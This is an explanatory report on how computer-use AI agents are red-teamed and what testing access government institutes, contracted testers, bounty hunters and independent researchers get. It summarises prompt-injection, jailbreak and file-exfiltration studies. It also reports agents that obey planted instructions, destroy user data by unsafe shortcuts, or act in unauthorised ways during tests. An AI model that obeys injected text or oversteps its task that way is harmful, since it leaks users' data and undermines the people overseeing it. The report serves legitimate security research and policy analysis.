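Alibaba, DeepSeek and 15 other companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The English text lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, but Singer (2025) confirms in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that DeepSeek took part.

The signatories promised to have red-teaming experts test their models before each release or update. On its face, this covers V4-Flash and every new Qwen model, but it doesn't clearly cover the parts of an agent that surround the model, such as a harness or browser extension. The signatories separately committed to researching the risks of new applications, including agents, and sharing the findings with the public.

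The companies also promised to explain their models' capabilities, limitations and risks in documents such as service agreements. DeepSeek's warning about prompt injection would satisfy the promise to explain risks, although it contains no measurements. The companies did not promise to publish test results, and the commitments set no level at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

Singer compares the Chinese commitments with those that OpenAI, Anthropic and others made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both include red teaming and transparency. The Seoul commitments focus on thresholds for severe risks and what a company will do if a model crosses them, while the Chinese ones have more on data security and mention precautions for open-source releases.

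The Chinese commitments are voluntary, but they are backed by the industry ministry, which oversees both the alliance and the research academy CAICT that announced them. Singer expects this backing to give them particular weight, and notes that the alliance's earlier pledges became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed how they had carried out their promises. According to the Chinese security site Secrss, CAICT helped launch an expanded framework the same month and planned to support it through further disclosures and verification of tests. It is unclear whether any of the disclosures describe tests of an agent's actions.

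Alibaba has since joined two agreements specifically about agents. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) names it among 31 companies that signed a July pact on how agents collect and use personal data. In November it was one of 20 founders of a broader convention on developing agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The convention's eight aims include stronger security defences and protection of users' data. Neither report names DeepSeek as a participant or mentions a duty to publish safety test results.

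### Was the testing skipped or kept private?

A company that has published no test may have done none, or may have given the results only to the authorities. The second explanation is quite plausible for tests of what Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models write, because regulators see the results of the mandatory assessment but the public doesn't.

CAICT's own tests fit this pattern. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two models from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Its tests have found high risks in some Chinese models, but most of the results it reports are anonymous, so readers usually can't tell whose model failed. This may be changing slowly. In November 2025 CAICT published its security results for coding models in full for the first time, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

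The explanation is weaker for tests of agents' actions. The chatbot assessment does not cover them, and in May 2026 the government was still planning an evaluation system for agents. The July guidelines came out only six weeks before Harness and put the duty on whoever deploys the software. Regulators may have asked for results informally, but these rules would not have required DeepSeek to send them a prompt injection rate for Harness.

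The companies could also have tested their agents without disclosing it. Alibaba has the means, since it can run tens of thousands of simulated computers at once to train Qwen-CUA. DeepSeek's warning that Harness may obey embedded commands might reflect failures its staff had seen, or it might be a standard caution.

Operating in China does not prevent a company from publishing such results. Alibaba published an unflattering 16.4% attack success rate next to a competitor's 0.7%. Most likely, both companies tested their models' answers and reported at least some of those results privately, while DeepSeek either did not formally test Harness as an agent or did not share the results.

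### Who tests an agent built from open weights

With a hosted product, one company chooses the model, writes the harness, adds the safeguards and can test them together. Publishing weights splits this work between the publisher and whoever builds the agent. xlangai's model card, *Qwen CUA*, explains that the weights are only one part of an agent. Whoever builds the rest has to capture screenshots, check and carry out the model's actions, stop the model before sensitive actions and verify the outcome.

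Suppose a small travel agency uses Qwen-CUA to book trips like the one to Lisbon. It can't rely on the 16.4% figure, because the researchers measured it with their own harness and settings. The agency might do better if it blocks every website except the airline's and the hotel's, or worse if it lets the agent read customers' email and send messages without approval for each one. To find out, it would have to plant attacks in its own setup and repeat the test after any important change.

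xlangai recommends disposable environments and human approval for payments, uploads and the entry of passwords, with limits on files and network access enforced outside the model. It also advises against logged-in accounts and private data, which rules out much of what people want a computer-use agent for. The demonstration agent includes several of these controls, but its documentation describes a local development system that does not eliminate the risk of prompt injection. The licence allows anyone to leave the controls out.

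Many builders will lack the staff to do this testing well. They also can't count on a fix like OpenAI's, which improved Operator's monitor for every user within a day. If someone finds a new attack on Qwen-CUA, Alibaba can publish better weights, but each builder has to install them, and copies of the old weights will stay in use.

Open weights do make some testing easier. A builder can run as many attacks as it likes without the developer's permission, and nobody can change the model unannounced after the test. Outside researchers can repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, which was impossible for several of the studies Saban examined. But cost is a serious obstacle to testing Qwen-CUA. Its weights take up about 807 gigabytes, and the model card's instructions assume eight high-end graphics processors, so a small travel agency would probably have to rent the hardware before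 testing it.

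## How independent researchers get access

Anyone with the hardware can test Qwen-CUA without asking Alibaba. If an agent runs on its developer's servers, researchers can test it as customers after its release. But they need the developer's cooperation to test it before release, see how its safeguards work or switch them off, and developers give very few people this access.

The table lists the main routes to a hosted agent from the deepest access to the shallowest, with open weights in the last row:

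| Route | Who can use it | When | What they can examine | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Before and after release | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | The institute and the developer each publish some results |
| Contracted testers | Firms and experts the developer chooses | Mostly before release | Early versions of the product | Often the developer; some firms publish reports |
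| Private bounties | Invited or accepted researchers | Before or after release | The product, usually for one kind of failure | Usually subject to the developer's rules |
| Public bounties | Anyone who accepts the rules | After release | The product as customers get it | Usually subject to the developer's rules |
| Research credits | Researchers whose projects the developer accepts | After release | The model, through a programming interface | The researcher |
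| Ordinary accounts | Any customer | After release | The product as customers get it | The researcher, within the terms of use |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | After publication | The whole model, but not a finished product | The researcher |

### Government institutes

CAISI is part of the US standards agency NIST. In August 2024, its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Both companies later renegotiated the agreements to fit CAISI's new directives, and more companies signed in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

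*'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta had still not signed the agreement in late June, when the White House was urging it to submit its models. Meta released Muse eleven weeks later. It is unclear whether Meta had signed by then or has since.

In August 2026 the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most powerful models. The executive order behind it asks companies to share previews with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The National Security Agency has a key role, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

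The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not yet check how much time the testers would get or whether they would examine agents as well as models. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

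The UK AI Security Institute, a British government research body, also works with OpenAI and Anthropic on a voluntary basis. Both companies have given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It is unclear what the institutes may publish without a company's consent.

### Two government tests of ChatGPT agent

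The testing of ChatGPT agent is a detailed public example of how governments test a computer-use agent. Both institutes had access before the launch, but their most important findings were about different harms.

The UK institute began in May 2025. It tested whether a user could get past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and in GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company provided:

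- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards;
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the chain of thought of its monitors, the models that check conversations for dangerous content;
- test setups with particular protections, and the system that bans accounts, switched off.

The testers could therefore attack one layer at a time and see why a monitor had let something through. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week. When the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked again.

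This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. As a result, OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers and corrected settings that had let dangerous material into or out of the product without triggering moderation.

OpenAI reports in the system card for ChatGPT agent that the UK institute found seven universal jailbreaks in early versions of the agent over four rounds of testing. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI had patched all seven by launch day, when it published the card.

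CAISI also took part in the biological tests, using questions OpenAI supplied, but its most important findings were about the agent's security. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the version OpenAI had released.

CAISI found two new traditional security vulnerabilities in the software of ChatGPT agent, rather than in the model. At first CAISI thought attackers could not use them because OpenAI's other security measures would block the attempt. It then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the full chain worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities.

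A successful attacker could remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. For someone booking the Lisbon trip, those could include their email and airline accounts.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, but that figure doesn't show how long the flaws had existed. The agent was already in wide release, so its first users had been exposed to an attack that pre-launch testing had missed.

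Testing the model alone could not have revealed this attack, because part of it depended on the software around the model. Conventional security reviewers might have found the two flaws and dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did. Finding the whole chain took people who understood both AI and software security and had time to keep investigating after the first result looked harmless.

Most of this detail comes from the companies being tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the UK institute's statement confirm the work but refer readers to the companies' own posts. Neither gives its own count of attacks.

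The institutes did similar work for Anthropic. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, they attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide forbidden requests in ciphers, and Anthropic changed the design of the filters in response.

### Testing a model with its safeguards off

Government access can include running models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The UK institute did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and reported on both models in December 2026.

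The institute received GPT-6.2 Astra before release and tested it from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model a few days later. The institute already had a test ready, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that had taken five months to design, build and secure. An academic group given the same four days without a test ready could have done much less.

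The test network followed many good security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. A setup error affected the test, so the results may overstate how easily the models would break into a correctly configured network.

The institute published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, so customers could use the model before they could read the institute's findings on its hacking ability.

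The results in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) come from tests without safeguards, and the institute notes that they do not reflect performance in public deployment. Even so, this type of access lets outside researchers tell whether a harmful task failed because the model couldn't do it or because a safeguard stopped it, which they can't determine from an ordinary account.

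The same method would be useful for computer-use agents. Testers could give a dot a mailbox full of planted instructions, once with OpenAI's separate check on actions and once without it. It is unclear whether either institute has tested dots, ChatGPT Work or Muse this way.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes unflattering results even though developers grant it access voluntarily. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It has also published a report on an agent that behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of the institute's cyber tests, and has since changed its security arrangements. Researchers with this depth of access therefore need a well-secured place to run tests, which few universities have.

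### Contracted testers

Developers also choose outside firms and individuals to test a product before launch. OpenAI gave 16 experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety an early version of ChatGPT agent's web interface, with early safeguards in place. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI reports that before launch it reviewed these 16 sets and, for each one, either fixed the problem or decided that the content was allowed.

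FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the same safeguards. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defence. It also warned that the system relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that the monitoring could be a single point of failure. FAR.AI still concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

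OpenAI published that criticism in its system card, so a contracted tester's doubts sometimes reach the public. The card has much less detail on outside testing for prompt injection, a risk that ordinary users are more likely to face.

Some evaluators publish their own reports. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, gives scores by type of task. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored about the same on avoiding detection (52% compared with 51%). Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI had a right to review or delay the report.

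Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the UK institute's hardened network did not stop it. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", and the setup error may have helped the model in the UK test. This difference is a good reason to give more than one evaluator access, particularly when a developer chooses and pays the first.

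### Research credits and competitions

Researchers without a contract can apply for help paying to use a model. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic had a similar program for work on AI safety. The terms may have changed. It is unclear whether Meta or Alibaba offers anything comparable for testing agents.

Credits of that size would cover many small tests like Saban's, whose automated attacks cost about $10 to run. But the credits pay for access only to the bare model, not to the developer's own product.

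OpenAI also planned a trusted access programme for ChatGPT agent, in which vetted customers in fields such as biodefence would get a less restricted version. The programme is for people who need answers the normal product refuses, so it does not help researchers who want to test whether the agent can be hijacked.

Public competitions are open to people who have no relationship with a developer. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes work that CAISI did with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several AI companies, using attacks from one such event. Competitions bring in many more attackers than a single firm could employ, but the organisers choose the models and scenarios. A participant who suspects that Muse reads private messages can't investigate this unless the competition covers it.

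### Bug bounties

The rules of a bug bounty influence which flaws people look for.

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that might not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injections that hijack another person's agent, including ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's browser, and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. It also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions.

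The injection must work at least half the time. This saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it excludes attacks that could be dangerous. An injection that works 10% of the time would not qualify, although an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent worked about 50% of the time, so it would have been right at the limit.

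Jailbreaks are out of scope, as are other ways around OpenAI's content rules that don't lead to demonstrable harm. Mistakes and overreach might qualify under a broader category for harmful agent actions if the researcher can show that the harm is plausible and material. Paying with the company card might meet that test, but booking the wrong hotel might not.

OpenAI runs separate, application-only bounties for some jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. Applications opened on 23 April, the date on the model's system card, and closed on 22 June. Testing took place in the desktop version of Codex, but it covered the model's written answers, not its actions on screen.

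OpenAI has had another bounty, for ordinary security flaws, since April 2023. It had rewarded 409 reports by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Outsiders have therefore found many flaws, but the total covers all of OpenAI's products, so it doesn't measure how secure the agents are.

Meta's bounty for Muse pays much more than OpenAI's biological one. According to Sheasha, the maximum is $300,000 for a valid report, and a prompt injection that affects one user can earn up to $130,000. Skilled attackers therefore have a reason to spend weeks on an attack against a single mailbox. Researchers in the earlier private round could test Muse before its public release.

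It is unclear which failures the Muse bounty excludes. Before Muse came out, Meta's general bounty rules covered privacy and security problems in its language models, such as a way to extract training data, and excluded spam, social engineering and denial-of-service attacks. Those rules don't settle whether Meta would pay for a report that Muse had booked an Airbnb without permission, since no attacker is involved.

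Anthropic's May 2025 bounty was invitation-only and paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers. The bounty covered dangerous requests from users, not attacks on an agent through a web page. It is unclear whether Anthropic now pays researchers who find prompt injections against Claude in Chrome or Cowork.

### Ordinary accounts and their limits

Researchers can run some important tests with an ordinary account. Reuters and its partners used the normal apps to show that Muse could read Signal messages. Mistakes and overreach are often easy to study this way, because the researcher only has to give the agent a harmless task and watch what it does.

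Attacks are harder to study because they can break the terms of use. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI says users may not bypass its protective measures, including its safety mitigations. Anthropic's usage policy has required prior authorisation for jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at producing harmful output. A researcher who hides an instruction on their own mock hotel page and sends their own agent to read it harms nobody, but an automated system may not be able to distinguish this test from a criminal preparing a real attack.

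The company can then close the account. Before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran two days of its red teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. The system flagged every active red teamer for human review, and OpenAI's staff banned their accounts. The enforcement test was successful, but it also shows that an uninvited tester doing the same work could be banned.

OpenAI had switched off account bans for the UK institute's testers. By the end of that project, finding a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Someone using an ordinary account would probably be banned before finding one, so a lack of published jailbreaks from independent researchers is weak evidence that none exist.

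Location can also delay or prevent testing. Researchers in the EU got dots and Muse later than Americans did, and the Qwen app's shopping and payment functions are for users in China.

Hosted products such as ChatGPT Work also change while researchers are studying them. If an attack stops working after a few days, the researcher may not know whether OpenAI fixed the flaw, changed the model or adjusted a classifier.

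Researchers can get more control by testing the model through a programming interface, where they can often choose the version. But this doesn't test the rest of the product, so it can't reveal flaws like the ones CAISI found. With open weights, researchers can inspect and alter the entire model, which is more access than either government institute usually gets.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

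In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which asked developers for two commitments to protect independent researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension.

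The second promise is harder to keep because a company has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious account while the activity is still going on, whereas it can decide whether to sue after it has seen what a person did with a flaw. If it spares everyone who claims to be a researcher, criminals will make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, and offer a proper appeal to those who lose their accounts.

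OpenAI has adopted part of the idea by promising, in *Security & privacy*, safe harbour for good-faith testing under its bug bounty programme. That should reassure researchers looking for flaws the bounty covers. It is less clear what protection researchers have when testing jailbreaks, which the safety bounty excludes, or whether the promise prevents an automatic ban.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they give access under the code. This protection applies only if the evaluators follow rules against deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data. The company may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it covers only evaluators the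 company has accepted, not everyone with an account.

### What the rules require

The EU code also requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release if it could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including to versions with the fewest safeguards.

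OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Meta refused, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was among the signatories that summer. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, so companies that don't sign it still have legal duties but can propose another way to meet them.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires disclosure instead. Large developers must publish how they approach catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the way California implements the law will affect how other governments regulate AI.

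SB 53 and the EU code are aimed at much more severe harms than the everyday failures of computer-use agents, such as a hidden instruction that makes an agent empty one traveller's mailbox. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU code deals mainly with risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

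American companies also made a more general promise on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and Meta, OpenAI's president and other executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Each company is to have an independent external auditor assess whether its internal controls work and a board committee review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

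Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether these steps could become law. An audit of controls could confirm that Meta has a procedure for testing Muse before each update, but the auditor would have to attack Muse to find out whether it can be hijacked. It is unclear whether the accord requires such an attack or whether the public would see the result.

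## What independent tests have found

Independent researchers have published attack success rates ranging from zero to 100% for agents. Much of this spread comes from differences in the age of the models, the skill of the attackers and how testers chose and counted tasks. Most of these studies tested models in the researchers' own harnesses rather than the products that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta sell.

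### RedTeamCUA and the early agents

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text on a website could get an agent to damage the user's own computer or steal files from it. The test environment connected a virtual Linux desktop to copies of a file-sharing service, a workplace chat program and a forum like Reddit. In a typical test, the user asks the agent to install software by following advice on one of these sites, and an attacker has added a harmful step to the advice. The attacker can write only where any visitor could, such as in a comment or a chat message.

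The researchers combined 9 ordinary tasks with 24 attacker goals in four wordings to make 864 tests. They ran each test three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. In the main experiment, they started each agent on the page containing the attack, so that an agent couldn't appear safe just because it failed to find that page.

Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of the tests against GPT-4o, 42.9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator. For Operator, the researchers assumed an attentive user who stops the attack whenever Operator prompts them. When they simulated a user who approves everything, Operator's rate rose to 30.9%.

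GPT-4o tried to carry out the attacker's instructions in 92.5% of the tests, so it often failed only because it lacked the skill. This suggested that more capable agents might be easier to exploit. To find out, the researchers took 50 of the most successful attacks and had agents do the whole task from the beginning, including finding the right page:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Operator | 10% |
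| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the attack in 15 of the 50 tests. Opus 4.5 failed to reach it in only two, and it could usually complete what the attacker wanted. Opus 4.6 was just as capable. It recognised the attack in half of the tests, compared with three tests for Opus 4.5, but the attack succeeded in all of the remaining tests.

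The Operator results are also an outside check on OpenAI's prompt injection monitor. In the 50 full-length tests, the monitor stopped Operator 30 times, and requests for the user's permission blocked three more attacks. Five attacks succeeded without setting off the monitor, which had caught 76 of 77 attacks in OpenAI's own test.

In August 2026, Alibaba's researchers reported a rate of 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. Some of the difference from Opus 4.6 probably comes from the choice of tasks, since Liao and colleagues had picked the 50 attacks that worked best. The attacks had also been public for more than a year by then, so Anthropic could have trained its models to resist them.

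### No successes in 140 attempts

By 2026, published studies had reported attack success rates of 42–98%. Saban, of the AI evaluation company Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that these figures mostly came from older models such as GPT-4o, or from the weakest model in each study. Some figures also counted incomplete attacks. For instance, the 58.3% reported for the WASP benchmark is the share of cases in which the agent began to follow the attacker's instructions, while the attacker achieved the goal in at most 17%.

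To see whether the same techniques still worked, Saban built eight mock websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal. Saban then wrote 56 attack templates by hand, some based on descriptions in the earlier papers, and accessed the models through their developers' programming interfaces.

Of the benchmark's 793 runs, 564 were short tasks with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in 6–7% of those runs, always by getting the agent to stop work, for example with a notice that the task was already complete. No attack succeeded in 140 longer runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though the true success rate could be as high as 2.6%.

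The evidence is thinner for the best-known published techniques. Saban imitated them in 40 runs, but the agent could complete its normal task in only 28. A result of zero in those 28 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

One of Saban's checks suggests that the models themselves have changed. The attacks still failed when Saban gave Sonnet 4.6 standing instructions to follow any notices it saw on a page, so the model's resistance didn't depend on a developer writing careful instructions.

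Saban concedes that hand-written attacks are weaker than those of an attacker who adapts, and thinks this explains most of the gap with the earlier studies. The highest success rate in those studies, 98% against GPT-4o, came from RL-Hammer, a program that learned by trial and error which wording worked. Such programs can produce strange text that looks little like the attacks in a model's safety training.

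Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the objection. Attacks that had failed were far more successful against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 after being rewritten, although both models are newer than the ones Saban tested. Even attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on 29% of tasks against GPT-5.5.

Saban also reports tests without an adaptive attacker. In 5 of 20 runs with malicious text in the image of a page, the newer models began to do what the attacker wanted, mostly by going to a site set up to collect data. Login pages usually stopped them there. In a similar test with pop-ups, the models began to follow the attacker's instructions in 1 of 30 runs.

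Saban's result of zero successful attacks is good evidence that copying known tricks by hand rarely works on these two models in a browser, but not that the models would resist an attacker with time to experiment.

### The public competition

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe used human attackers, who can invent techniques that no benchmark includes. Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people took part.

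In the computer-use scenarios, 3.13% of attack attempts succeeded, compared with 4.82% for agents that used text-based tools and 2.51% for coding agents. Computer-use rates differed widely between models, at 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model overall, but attacks against it succeeded almost twice as often through the screen as through text-based tools (0.6%).

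After the competition, the researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, while 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. NIST also highlights this pattern. An attacker may not need to study a weaker model at all to target its users, because an attack developed against a stronger model will often work.

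The competition was only partly independent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped design the scenarios, and employees of the first three co-wrote the paper. However, participants did not know which model they were attacking, and the results were unflattering for several of the companies involved.

The models date from 2025, and most ran without reasoning. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection.

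Attacks on real websites are usually cruder. Chen and colleagues found 58,036 pages containing an injection among those a deployed browser agent had read over a year. The injections they tried rarely succeeded in their original form. This suggests that many people now planting injections haven't tested them on the latest models, though they could start.

A low attack success rate on such pages doesn't always mean the model resisted the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that models sometimes avoided an attack only because the page was too long for them to process. Some models also warned the user about an injection and then followed it anyway.

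### Harm from ordinary requests

OS-BLIND, the benchmark in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, uses only instructions that look harmless. In 159 of its 300 tasks, the danger is in the agent's environment, such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the harm comes from the request itself, as with a request involving a document that contains passwords.

Claude Opus 4.5 caused harm in 48.0% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73.0%. Both did worse when the danger was in the environment, such as a fake login page, although a person would often find that easier to spot than a password buried in a document. Opus 4.5 fell for 44% of the pop-ups and Sonnet 4.5 for 94%.

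In the multi-agent system that raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to 92.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5 divided up the task and Sonnet 4.5 carried it out. The division of labour is a more likely cause of the increase than GPT-5 itself, because the rate was still about 91% when Sonnet 4.5 did both jobs.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) examines a narrower problem, in which the agent can finish a task either safely or by an easier route that does damage. The researchers took 40 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already do and created 45 versions with a hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser history. The researchers added entries from other sites, so an agent that deletes the whole history completes the task but also destroys records the user wanted to keep.

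Sonnet 4.5 completed all 45 tasks but did 17 of them (37.8%) unsafely. It did worst on tasks where the shortcut overwrote or deleted files. With so few tasks, the true rate of unsafe completion could be from about 25% to 52%.

The researchers then had a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, review each action before it happened, which reduced unsafe completions from 17 to 15. The reviewer turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. Gemini had judged 79.9% of actions correctly in a separate test of single actions, but it did much worse on actions from the tasks with hazards, where a harmful step tends to look like normal progress.

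These rates seem to conflict with the low rates for prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in four of the studies, which makes the comparison easier:

| Test | Source of the harm | Failure rate | What affects the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Prompt injection | 1.0% | Counts every attempt, including clumsy ones |
| RedTeamCUA | Prompt injection | 60% | Uses attacks that had worked well on earlier agents |
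| OS-BLIND | Ordinary request in a risky setting | 73.0% | Counts a task if any of three runs causes harm |
| OSGuard | Unsafe shortcut | 37.8% | Every task contains a tempting shortcut |

Counting explains part of the difference, but the tests also differ in what the model has to notice. An injection is text from a stranger that conflicts with the user's request, and developers can train a model to look for that conflict. Most of OS-BLIND and all of OSGuard contain no such text, so the agent has to work out for itself that a normal request will have a bad result. In a version of OS-BLIND rewritten with openly malicious instructions, the rate of harm fell substantially, so the models could recognise many of these harms when the user spelled them out.

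OS-BLIND's figures may also overstate the problem. A user who asks an agent to forward a document with passwords in it may know what the document contains and want it sent. The models OS-BLIND tested are also from 2025, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI rarely made the harmful bookings in the SEAM benchmark. The two benchmarks use different tasks, but the SEAM result suggests that OS-BLIND's 73.0% is no longer typical of the best models.

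### Security flaws in products

Benchmarks rarely include the software that a developer builds around its model. Outside researchers can find flaws in that software by attacking the product itself, but they usually report that an attack is possible without measuring how often it works.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released the Claude Cowork preview, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrated how an attacker could steal files through Cowork. The attack relied on a weakness in the sandbox, so a test of the model alone would not have revealed it.

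Anthropic already knew about the weakness. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had disclosed it in October 2025, more than two months before Cowork came out. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes PromptArmor's complaint that Anthropic had "acknowledged but not remediated" it. Anthropic therefore didn't need more testing to find the flaw, but it released Cowork, a product for office workers, without fixing it.

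Anthropic advised users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files. PromptArmor objected that this left users to deal with the risk, and the restriction is awkward for a tool meant to work on people's files. Anthropic also began changing Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. It is unclear how soon the change reached users or whether anyone outside Anthropic has tested it.

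PromptArmor later found a similar problem in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send emails and Teams messages without asking the user. Its report, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes a high attack success rate even with Claude Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's own desktop test, single attacks had succeeded against that model less than 0.5% of the time. A product that lets a model send data out unchecked can be insecure even if the model is resistant to attacks.

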